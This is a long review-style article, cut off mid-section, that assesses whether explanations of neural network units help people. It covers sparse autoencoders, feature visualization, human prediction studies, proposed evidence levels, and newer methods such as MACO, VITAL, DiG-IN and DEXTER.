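# Testing whether newer explanations of neural network units help people understand them

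## Units, explanations and what it means for one to be useful

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic automatically, so the people who build a network do not choose what its parts compute and usually do not know what they compute. Interpretability researchers try to find out. One of the main things they produce is an explanation of a single part, which is a picture or sentence meant to tell a person what that part responds to.

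Researchers have published many methods for producing such explanations, often with little evidence that they helped anyone understand the part being explained. This problem extends to explainable AI more broadly. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of that field, found that one in three papers evaluated their work with anecdotal evidence alone, and one in five ran a user study.

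### Units and dictionary features

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit of a neural network as any function that gives one number for each input. A unit can be a single neuron, a channel of an image network (one filter applied across the whole picture) or a weighted sum of many neurons. The number is called the unit's activation. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer produces for an input.

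*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) studied units from DINOv2, an image network, using photographs of birds. Unit 2174, the example used from here on, has a high activation on patches of a photograph that show leafless tree branches.

Ordinary neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron that activates strongly for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, in which the neurons examined in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

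Researchers usually attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more patterns than it has neurons, so the patterns share neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every pattern. Whatever the cause, a polysemantic unit is awkward to explain. Describing the neuron above as "cats" would account for its response to cats but not to cars.

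Researchers therefore look for better units than neurons. A dictionary feature is a direction in a layer's activations that is meant to stand for one pattern, and the most common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. For each patch of a photograph, DINOv2 gives a list of 384 numbers; call it e. The SAE's encoder converts e into a much longer list z, here 12,288 numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds e as a weighted sum of fixed directions d, plus a constant b:

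e ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₂₂₈₈d₁₂₂₈₈

Each direction d is one dictionary feature, and the matching entry of z is its activation. In the standard version, training reduces ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ê is the rebuilt list. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalizes the total size of the entries in z, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The SAE behind unit 2174 instead gets its zeros by picking the direction that best matches e, subtracting that direction's contribution, and repeating this on what remains, for 100 steps in total, so at most 100 of the 12,288 features are active on any patch.

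Neither procedure refers to people. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that even when an SAE rebuilds activations well with few active features, its directions may not match human concepts. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features recur when someone retrains the same SAE from a different random start, so they are not fixed properties of the network. A dictionary feature is a better candidate for explanation than a neuron, but only a test can show whether a person can understand it.

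### The forms an explanation takes

Exemplars, the simplest form of explanation, are real inputs that activate the unit strongly. For unit 2174, Chiaburu and colleagues showed people five photographs as exemplars, each divided into a grid of 16 patches with a score of 0, 1 or 2 on every patch. The scores amount to a coarse heatmap, which shows where in the image the unit is active.

A feature visualization is an artificial image that an optimization procedure changes step by step to raise a unit's activation. The result should exaggerate whatever the unit responds to; for a branch unit, one might hope to see dense, twig-like texture. Feature visualizations were popular long before outsiders tested them on people, and the results of those tests were disappointing. Studies often show participants several visual forms of explanation together. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx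 and colleagues (2026) gave participants one feature visualization, nine exemplars and nine heatmaps for every feature. A good score in such a study reflects the combination, so it doesn't show whether the feature visualization contributed anything.

Written explanations describe the pattern in words. For unit 2174, Google's language model Gemma received captions of the patches along with their activations, and generated the explanation that the unit responds to "the rough texture, knots, twists, and organic shapes of tree branches". The human participants wrote their own explanations from the photographs. Many simply named branches, one wrote "background/tree", and another wondered whether the unit had to do with the bird's habitat or its size.

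For a unit in a language model, the exemplars are passages of text with the words that activate the unit marked. Written explanations of language models can also describe a layer's whole activation at one point in a text instead of a single unit. One recent method that does this is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models. The first turns an activation into text, and the second rebuilds the activation from that text.

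### True, understood, useful

We can ask whether an explanation is true of the unit, whether a person understands it, and whether it helps the person do something. Papers often answer only one of these questions but present the result as an answer to all three.

Whether an explanation is true depends only on the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that an explanation should approximate the function from input to activation, so it should describe both the inputs that activate the unit and those that do not. "Plants" fits every exemplar of the branch unit but wrongly implies that the unit responds to grass. "Snowy twigs" is too narrow, because it excludes other branches that activate the unit. Readers cannot catch the first mistake from the exemplars alone, because all of them contain plants. Oikarinen and colleagues use these two kinds of error in sanity checks of the scores that grade written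 explanations. Barez and colleagues give a subtler case from language models, a feature that seems to detect words starting with S but stays inactive on "short" because a more specific feature responds to that word instead.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not establish that it accurately describes the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. They argue that a person who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, also warns that a fluent and persuasive explanation can miss the computations that influenced the output.

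Whether someone understands a feature is a fact about that person, but people judge their own understanding poorly. Colin and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. Some participants clicked on the place in a new image where they thought a feature was active, while others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Of the six networks tested, DINOv2 had the highest average confidence rating, 3.68, but the lowest clicking score, 71 on a scale where 50 is chance. A conventionally trained network of similar size scored 86, with slightly lower confidence.

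Naming the pattern correctly does not guarantee that a person can apply it. Most participants in the bird study named the branches, but when they scored the patches of ten new photographs, their scores correlated with the real activations at only 0.51 on average, where 1 would be perfect. Gemma, working from captions, reached 0.66. The human average is probably too high, because Chiaburu and colleagues had excluded five of their 21 participants, presumably those who understood least, for giving vague or missing descriptions of both units in the study.

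Usefulness is a difference between two groups of people, or between the same people in two conditions. Barez and colleagues write it as:

utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, without explanation)

They define a matching quantity for debugging, with "error fixed" in place of "correct prediction". Human usefulness here means a gain of this type, where people can predict, identify or do something with the explanation that they could not do as well without it. The most common way to measure it is a prediction task, in which a person uses the explanation to predict how the unit or the model will respond to a new input.

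An explanation can be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The risk is smaller when people predict a unit's activations, because their predictions are checked against the real ones, but a false explanation can still do well on some images. For example, explaining unit 2174 as "perched birds" would predict its activations quite well on bird photographs, because perched birds tend to sit on the branches the unit responds to, but would fail on pictures of empty trees.

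Conversely, an engineer may fully understand a true explanation of the branch unit and still be no closer to knowing why the network confuses two species of sparrow.

### From kinds of test to levels of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, introduced the standard way of classifying tests of explanations. Functionally grounded tests involve no people and use a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few parts an explanation has. Human-grounded tests give people a simplified task, which costs less and allows lay participants. Application-grounded tests give people the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. For these, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans help. They consider tests without people most appropriate once human experiments have validated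 the stand-in. Their central rule is that a paper's claim should match its type of test, so a paper that claims to help doctors should test doctors, or at least people doing a closely related task.

The human-grounded category is too broad for grading explanations of units. It includes both asking people which of two explanations they find better and forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from an explanation and an input. The DINOv2 result shows how much opinion and performance can differ. The scheme also has no place for the most familiar evidence, a page of attractive examples that a paper's authors picked. A five-level scale separates these cases.

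| Level | Evidence that people benefit | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; at most an automated score | Functionally grounded |
| 1 | The authors' own inspection, or examples they chose | Outside the scheme |
| 2 | People's ratings of the explanations | Human-grounded |
| 3 | People's measured success at prediction, against a baseline | Human-grounded |
| 4 | People's measured performance on a job, such as finding a model's fault | Application-grounded |

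An automated score is a number, computed without people, that is meant to measure the quality of an explanation. Even an excellent score alone leaves a method at level 0, because the level measures how far a method has been tested, not how well it did. A method that failed a careful prediction study therefore has a higher level than one whose authors only looked at the pictures and liked them, and we also know more about the method that failed.

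Two studies at the same level can differ enormously in worth, and three facts recorded beside the level account for much of the difference.

How much a test counts depends first on who ran it. Researchers testing their own method choose the task, the units and when to stop, and they have a method to promote. Their tests count, but a result from a group with no stake in the method counts for more.

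Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples among the field's standing problems, but a study can have a narrow sample even without cherry-picking. The bird study covered only two units, both among the most active in the SAE, because even two took participants 25 minutes on average. Colin and colleagues covered 500 to 1,300 features per network, after a pilot suggested that testing more features matters more than testing each one repeatedly. They chose features for their importance to the network's predictions on a fixed set of images. This is sensible, but it leaves open how well people would do on the rest of the dictionary.

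Readers most often miss the baseline, the score people would get without a useful explanation. In a common design, people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network (ResNet-50) and 53.6% for another (ViT-B/32), presumably because they could work out what the unit did not respond to. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 the more interpretable of the two, at 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when each score is measured from its new baseline.

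The sheet should therefore state whether the baseline is chance, people with no explanation, people with a rival explanation, or people with a placebo explanation, which has the right form but no information about the unit. A study that compares its participants only with chance can enter at level 3, but it has not measured whether the explanations are useful to people.

An invented paper illustrates the scale. Its method writes one sentence for each dictionary feature of an image network. The paper reports a high automated score over 5,000 units (level 0) and shows twelve good cases (level 1). Crowd workers rate 40 of the sentences at 4.3 out of 5 for clarity (level 2). Another 60 participants read the same 40 sentences, pick which of two new photographs activates the unit more, and are right 78% of the time (level 3). The 40 units are the ones with the best automated scores. The abstract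 also claims that the method helps engineers debug networks, but the paper has no evidence for this because it didn't test the method with engineers doing debugging.

The sheet lists a level 3 test that the authors ran on 40 units, selected by automated score, with chance as the baseline. On that evidence, the explanations appear to improve performance by 28 percentage points.

Suppose a second laboratory repeats the test and adds a placebo group, who read sentences belonging to other units. This group gets 61% right, which cuts the gain from 28 points to 17. The laboratory then repeats the comparison on 40 new units chosen at random, and people with the real sentences score 66% while people with the placebo score 60%. The measured benefit is now 6 points, although the method has stayed at level 3 throughout.

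## What people learned from feature visualization when outsiders tested it

Researchers used feature visualization, introduced in 2009, for about eleven years before anyone measured whether it helps people predict what a unit inside a network responds to. Much of the work in those years went into making the pictures clearer. The tests came from a group in Tübingen, Germany, that had no part in developing the method. People learned something from the pictures, but in the most direct comparison they learned more from ordinary photographs.

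### How the method works

For every pixel of an image, a program can calculate how much a small change in that pixel would raise or lower a unit's activation. Together these numbers form the gradient. Feature visualization starts from random noise, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient and repeats:

x_new = x + η ∇a(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. For a channel, a(x) is usually the average activation over the whole image. This procedure is called gradient ascent. Training a network uses much the same arithmetic, but changes the network instead of the images.

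*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the article that popularized the method, shows that gradient ascent on its own produces mostly noise and fine repeating patterns, which activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Regularization addresses this by adding constraints that push the image toward something more natural. One kind penalizes fine detail. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. A third uses a second model that has learned what photographs look like. Stronger constraints make the picture more realistic, but they also make it harder to tell which parts came from the unit and which from the constraint. Olah and colleagues mostly used random movements (shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees) over 2,560 steps, together with a change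 of coordinates that keeps fine patterns from dominating.

A single optimized image can also mislead. For one unit in GoogLeNet, a 2014 image network also known as Inception V1, the image had eyes and downward curves, as if the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images at once, with an added term that favored differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a color and texture close to dog fur.

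The main argument for optimizing images was that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes", as Olah and colleagues put it. Photographs that activate a feather unit will mostly show birds, so a person looking at them cannot easily tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. An optimized image should contain only what raises the activation. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the post announcing their article, went further and said that the team could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. The article itself was more cautious and said that feature visualization would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself.

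The article came with pictures for every channel in the network, so readers did not have to rely on a few chosen examples. But the evidence that the pictures helped anyone was the authors' own interpretation of them, which is level 1 on the scale.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested the method at level 3 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs from opposite extremes of a GoogLeNet unit's activation range and picked the one they thought activated the unit more strongly. Nine reference images on one side showed what activated the unit most, and nine on the other showed what activated it least. These were either feature visualizations made with the 2017 method or exemplars. In a third condition, participants saw no reference images.

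The first experiment tested ten participants, all familiar with this type of network, on 45 units, 36 of them randomly sampled. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with exemplars, but were close to chance without reference images. So feature visualizations were useful in the sense of the last section, improving accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points over no explanation. Exemplars, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, improved it by roughly 40.

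Participants were also much more often very confident in their correct answers when they had exemplars, and reached them about 3.7 seconds sooner. In interviews, a few called the synthetic images exhausting to understand. Participants also rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as explanations of strongly activating photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. Their ratings varied widely and averaged about neutral. The task used three units from a set chosen for being easy to interpret.

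A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, compared four displays of reference images. With the same eighteen images as before, participants scored 72% using feature visualizations and 91% using exemplars. With only one strongly activating image, they scored about 65% and 73%. Participants did better with exemplars in all four displays, including the two without weakly activating images, so the clues that Colin and colleagues found in such images cannot fully explain the advantage of exemplars.

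Expertise and the choice of units both made less difference than one might have guessed. In the second experiment, 13 of the 23 participants were lay people, and they did about as well as the experts. In the first, units that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were only slightly easier than random ones. That comparison used only nine picked units and ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives little support to the suspicion that the method owed its reputation to cherry-picking.

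One could object that exemplars had an unfair advantage because the two test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images, and that supporters of feature visualization had presented its independence from natural images as a strength. If an optimized image isolates what a unit responds to, it should help people recognize that pattern in a photograph. This answer seems right for the claim made in 2017, but it leaves open how exemplars and optimized images would compare on unusual inputs.

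### Covering part of the image

The first study did not directly test the claim about causes. An exemplar full of birds can help people predict that a unit will respond to other photographs of birds, even if the unit responds only to the feathers. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore designed a task in which correlations should help less, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

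Researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about a sixth of the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes, and not to the whole head, should be able to tell which square reduces the activation more.

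The experiment had five conditions, with 50 crowd workers in each: nine feature visualizations, nine exemplars, a mixture of both, exemplars blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, and no reference images. The two first authors also did every condition themselves to estimate the best that people could do. The analysis covers 7,350 trials on 18 units: 4,500 crowd-worker answers to the real questions, 750 attention checks, and 2,100 trials by the two authors.

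Participants were right about 67% of the time with feature visualizations, and between 66% and 67% of the time with the other three kinds of reference image. Those who saw no reference images scored 60%, well above chance, because people can often guess that covering the main object will matter more than covering a patch of sky. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered would have scored 63% without any knowledge of the unit. Participants with feature visualizations therefore scored 7 points higher than those without reference images, and about 4 points higher than this rule would have.

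The synthetic images therefore had no measurable advantage on the task where the 2017 argument predicted one. But the task may also be too hard, or the square too crude, to separate a good explanation from a mediocre one. Even with the blurred exemplars, which mark the part of each image that matters most, people scored no higher than 67%, and the authors themselves did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers. I would therefore give more weight to the two-photograph results when comparing feature visualizations with exemplars, and more to the covering task as evidence that any of these explanations helps only modestly.

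The same paper repeated the two-photograph task with 260 crowd workers. Accuracy was again higher with exemplars (84%) than with feature visualizations (65%).

| Study | Task | Participants | Feature visualizations | Exemplars | No images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | Two photographs | 10 experts | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | Two photographs | 23 experts and lay people | 72% | 91% | Not tested |
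| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), repeat | Two photographs | 260 crowd workers | 65% | 84% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) | Covered image | 250 crowd workers | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The 82% from the first experiment is the highest of the three scores for feature visualizations on the two-photograph task, so quoting it alone makes the method look better than the full results do. Feature visualizations scored 17 points lower with the crowd workers than with the ten experts, while exemplars scored 8 points lower. The cause of the drop is unclear because the experiments differed in their units and procedures as well as their participants.

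The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of this research, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, states that feature visualization conveys no more information to people than simple baselines. This is accurate if the baseline is exemplars. The visualizations do convey some information, since in both tasks people did better with them than with no images.

### Newer and larger networks

GoogLeNet was already old when these studies appeared, and there was reason to hope newer networks would be easier to understand. A larger network can divide its patterns among more units, so each unit might respond to fewer of them. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this hope by using the two-photograph task on 84 randomly selected units from each of nine networks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8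 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. With exemplars, people scored around 80% on every network, and slightly lower on the newer designs than on GoogLeNet. The team designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points, the smallest they thought would matter in practice, so it cannot rule out smaller ones. And 89 million parameters is small by current standards, so the finding is weak evidence about the largest vision models in use today.

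Researchers had tuned the 2017 feature visualization method on GoogLeNet, and the same settings could produce bad images on other networks. To keep poor settings from skewing the results, Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the diversity setting separately for each unit and kept only settings whose images activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. People still did better with exemplars on all seven networks where the study compared the two. It left out feature visualizations for the other two networks, both vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to make them. The synthetic images worked better on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, as earlier work had predicted, but people still did much better with exemplars there.

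The most worrying result came when the team made the test photographs less extreme. In the standard task, these come from the two extremes of a unit's range. For two of the networks, the team instead used photographs such as those at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than 99% of images do. Scores with exemplars fell sharply, and scores with feature visualizations fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognize the unit's strongest responses, but not much about the rest of its behavior.

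### Pictures that have nothing to do with the unit

The studies described so far measured what people learned from the pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the pictures don't have to reflect the unit's normal behavior.

In their first demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues started with two ordinary units, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to donuts. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from images produced by feature visualization. The two are easy to tell apart because the optimization starts from noise and never produces images that look like photographs. A new unit then passes on the feather unit's activation when the input is a photograph, and the donut unit's activation when it is not. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. They did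 this for every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a slight variation, they made the units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

A second trick needs no classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, about ten times as strongly in Borowski and colleagues' data. Geirhos and colleagues used this gap by adding components that have no effect at normal activation levels but dominate above them. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

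These networks were deliberately built to mislead, so they matter mainly to someone like an auditor, who may have to inspect a model from a company that wants to hide something. A test on an unmodified GoogLeNet is more relevant to ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues took the visualization for a class, such as cats, and compared the activations it caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of cats. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored about 0, which means the activations for the "cat" visualization were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for a photograph of an airplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

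A low score on this check is a plausible reason why photographs help people more, but it does not prove that people can learn nothing from a picture. The check also covers only the output units of one network.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what feature visualization can guarantee. Suppose someone knows only a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most half the range. No rule for predicting activations from the visualizations can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there is another with exactly the same visualizations on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for much simpler kinds of function.

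It is a worst-case result, however. Real units are not chosen by an adversary, and Borowski's participants predicted them far better than chance. The theorem means that this success depends on regularities in trained networks that people cannot confirm from the visualizations alone. A similar worry applies to exemplars, which also come from the extremes of a unit's activation, and Geirhos and colleagues note that others have found ways to manipulate those too.

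### How much of the case for feature visualization survives

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploration but not for confirmation, and always together with other evidence such as photographs from the dataset. Olah and colleagues did much the same with the dog unit, where the synthetic images suggested fur and the photographs confirmed it. On this view, a prediction task is too strict a test, because the picture only has to give a researcher an idea worth checking.

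That may be true, but none of these studies tested it. A test would compare the hypotheses of people who started from feature visualizations with those of people who started from exemplars. The closest evidence comes from the mixed condition in the covering task, where people saw five exemplars and four feature visualizations together and did no better than with exemplars alone. This is weak evidence against the reply, because results in that task differed little between any of the conditions. Still, exemplars suggest hypotheses too, and people read them faster.

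Feature visualization is more likely to help when no available photographs resemble the inputs a researcher wants to understand. Every test image in the three studies of people came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, though some had a square added. Exemplars from the collection can't directly show how a unit will react to inputs unlike anything in it, a limitation Olah and colleagues mentioned in 2017. It is still unknown whether synthetic images help with such inputs.

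The other reply is that the experiments tested only one generation of the method. This is correct, and Borowski and colleagues list it among their caveats. All the human results above concern the 2017 procedure or a retuned version of it. They come from overlapping teams, so they are independent of the method's inventors but not of each other. Newer procedures produce quite different images, and people might score higher with them. But the 2017 images also looked convincing and came with a good argument for why they should work better than photographs, so a newer method that has both of these advantages but hasn't been tested on people is in the same position as feature visualization before 2020.

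## Checking which newer methods for vision models have been tested on people

MACO, VITAL, DiG-IN and DEXTER, four methods for making explanatory images that appeared between 2023 and 2025, all came with a user study, which is a clear improvement on the first eleven years of feature visualization. However, only the MACO and VITAL teams asked people to predict what a unit responds to. Neither team compared its images with exemplars, which had worked better than the 2017 images in every two-photograph test.

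To grade a method, readers therefore have to look past the words "user study" in an abstract and find out what participants saw, what they had to do, and what the researchers compared their results with. This information is often in the appendix. VITAL's only prediction test is in its supplement, and MACO's appendix contains a pilot result that should make readers careful with any score on the same task.

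Many of the tests are also partial. Some evaluate an output of the method other than its explanations of units, and others show people several explanations at once.

### Newer kinds of feature visualization

The 2017 method produces poor images on many newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, blame an excess of fine detail. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad to very fine, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). On a vision transformer, the 2017 method put much more strength into the finest waves than photographs have. Their own method, MACO, keeps the magnitudes fixed at their average over a large collection of photographs and changes only the phases:

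x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image x. Gradient ascent changes only φ. The reasoning is that people recognize objects mainly by phase, so changing the phases is still enough to form whatever objects the image needs. MACO can also add a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that mattered little during the optimization.

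Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the covering task from the last section, in which people choose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. One group saw images from the 2017 method, two groups saw MACO images, one with the mask and one without, and a fourth group saw no such images. Everyone answered 57 questions, covering 19 units in each of three networks.

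The odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with masked MACO images as with no images, and 2.5 times as high with unmasked ones. For example, if people were right 60% of the time without images, doubling the odds would raise this to 75%. The 2017 images raised the odds by about 30%, too little to distinguish from no effect. So MACO has a level 3 result with the right kind of baseline, a comparison with people who saw no images.

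In a pilot with 42 people, participants who saw no images were right 83% of the time, because one of the two squares often landed on the background. Without this control group, Fel and colleagues might have taken 83% for a success. They then made the task harder by moving that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

The study's main weakness is that all 19 units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class such as peacock, broccoli or computer mouse. These units already have labels, so people don't need a picture to learn what they are for. A fair comparison would have given one group the label, such as the word "peacock", as the explanation, but no group received it. The study did not include hidden units, which have no labels and are the ones that need explaining. Fel and colleagues also caution that realistic images do not necessarily explain a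 network well, and that a network may rely on patterns that a natural-looking image cannot show.

Two later works add little to the evidence on MACO. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same experiment again, so it doesn't count as a replication. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the study of six networks from the first section, showed people MACO images for hidden features, but always together with exemplars and heatmaps, so its results don't isolate the effect of the MACO images.

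Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stopped maximizing the activation altogether. Their method starts from real images. For an output unit, these are random photographs of the class, and for a hidden unit they are the patches of training photographs that activate it most. VITAL records the activations that these images cause in several layers, then adjusts an artificial image until its own activations have a similar distribution. For each channel, it sorts both lists of activations from lowest to highest and reduces the average squared difference between them:

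loss = (1/n) Σ (z₍ᵢ₎ − z′₍ᵢ₎)²

Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest activation for the artificial image, and z′₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest for the real ones. An image that repeats the same dog's eye many times would have too many high activations, so the method avoids it. For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit. Otherwise the image might, for example, include grass just because the animals in the reference photographs stood on it.

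In the main user study, 58 volunteers rated how well images for ten classes matched the class names and how well images for ten hidden units matched the reference patches. They also described nine class images in their own words, and a program measured how close each description was to the class name. VITAL did better than MACO in all three parts.

The second part is nearly circular, because participants compared VITAL's images with patches whose statistics the images were built to share. The third part is better evidence. Participants did not know the answer, and the median similarity of their descriptions to the right class was more than 0.2 higher with VITAL than with the other methods. But it used only output units, so it has the same weakness as the MACO study.

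The supplement to *VITAL* describes a second study, which used the MACO protocol to test 42 people on four output units and nine hidden ones. For the hidden units, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method run on MACO's settings. These percentages fit 126 answers per method, or three from each person. That would make 120 correct answers for VITAL, 112 for MACO and 110 for the 2017 method, so VITAL's lead over MACO would be eight answers across nine units.

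There was also no group without images. People in the MACO pilot scored 83% on this kind of task without any images, so the images may account for only a small part of these scores.

This small study is also an outside test of MACO on hidden units, where MACO led the older method by only two answers. The advantage that Fel and colleagues found on output units may therefore not carry over to hidden ones. However, the VITAL team was promoting a rival method, and 126 answers are too few to show that MACO and the older method are equal.

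VITAL also needs exemplars, since it builds the image for a hidden unit from the patches that activate the unit most. A researcher could show people those patches instead. The main question about VITAL is whether its artificial image helps people more than the patches it summarizes, but neither of its studies had a group that saw only the patches.

### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model is a program that turns random noise into a realistic picture step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses one to visualize units, adjusting the starting noise and the numerical form of the prompt until the finished picture activates the unit strongly. The results look much more like photographs than MACO's do. However, Fel and colleagues point out that with any method of this type, one cannot tell which details come from the network under study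 and which from the picture generator.

DiG-IN's main user study is a partial test. Participants rated counterfactual images, which are photographs altered just enough that the network assigns them to a different class. They preferred DiG-IN's images 59.5% of the time and an earlier method's 18.1% of the time. This is level 2 evidence for the counterfactuals, but it doesn't apply to the pictures of single units, which serve a different purpose.

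For the unit pictures, Augustin and colleagues offer examples. In the best one, four units all respond to some kind of water. Each unit reacted strongly to the picture made for it and not to the pictures made for the other three, which suggests that the pictures capture real differences between the units. The example does not show that a person could work out those differences from the pictures, so the unit pictures are at level 1.

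*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts the prompt, but restricts it to ordinary words. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence, a diffusion model draws the result, and the method keeps changing the words until the picture activates the unit strongly. The final prompt is therefore itself a short written explanation. For a whole class, DEXTER makes 50 such pictures and captions them, and a language model turns the captions into a report on what the network relies on, including possible biases.

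A hundred crowd workers compared DEXTER's images with heatmaps of the regions that the network had used, and said whether the two were similar in appearance, in meaning, or in neither. DEXTER's images received more "meaning" answers and fewer "neither" answers than those of an earlier diffusion method, which received more "appearance" answers. The workers also gave DEXTER's bias reports an average rating of 4.0 out of 5.

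For the second result, Carnemolla and colleagues told the raters beforehand which biases the training data contained. The ratings therefore show that the reports seemed accurate and clear to people who already knew the answer, but not that the reports help people find biases. A prediction task could have tested this by giving the same reports to people who did not know which network had the skewed training data and asking them to pick it out. DEXTER is currently at level 2.

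*Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a method that starts from a real photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit. The result shows both where the unit responds and what it responds to in that photograph, which could help people tell which part of an exemplar matters. The paper supports the method with examples and a check that the network processes the altered images along much the same internal route as natural ones. This check helps establish whether the images accurately represent the network, but it doesn't involve people.

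### Neurons against dictionary features

All the methods above try to explain a given unit better. Dictionary methods look for units that are easier to explain in the first place. One of them, CRAFT, uses matrix factorization. Take a table A of a layer's activations, with one row per image and one column per neuron. CRAFT approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ, where no entry of Z or D is negative

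Each column of D is a dictionary feature, which is a fixed mixture of neurons, and Z contains the features' activations on each image. This resembles the sparse autoencoder from the first section, but no value in D or Z can be negative, so features can't cancel each other out.

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran the largest comparison of the two kinds of unit. They recruited 481 people for three experiments and analyzed the answers of 392. The first two experiments used ResNet50 and the third used VGG16, an older network, with 80 neurons from each.

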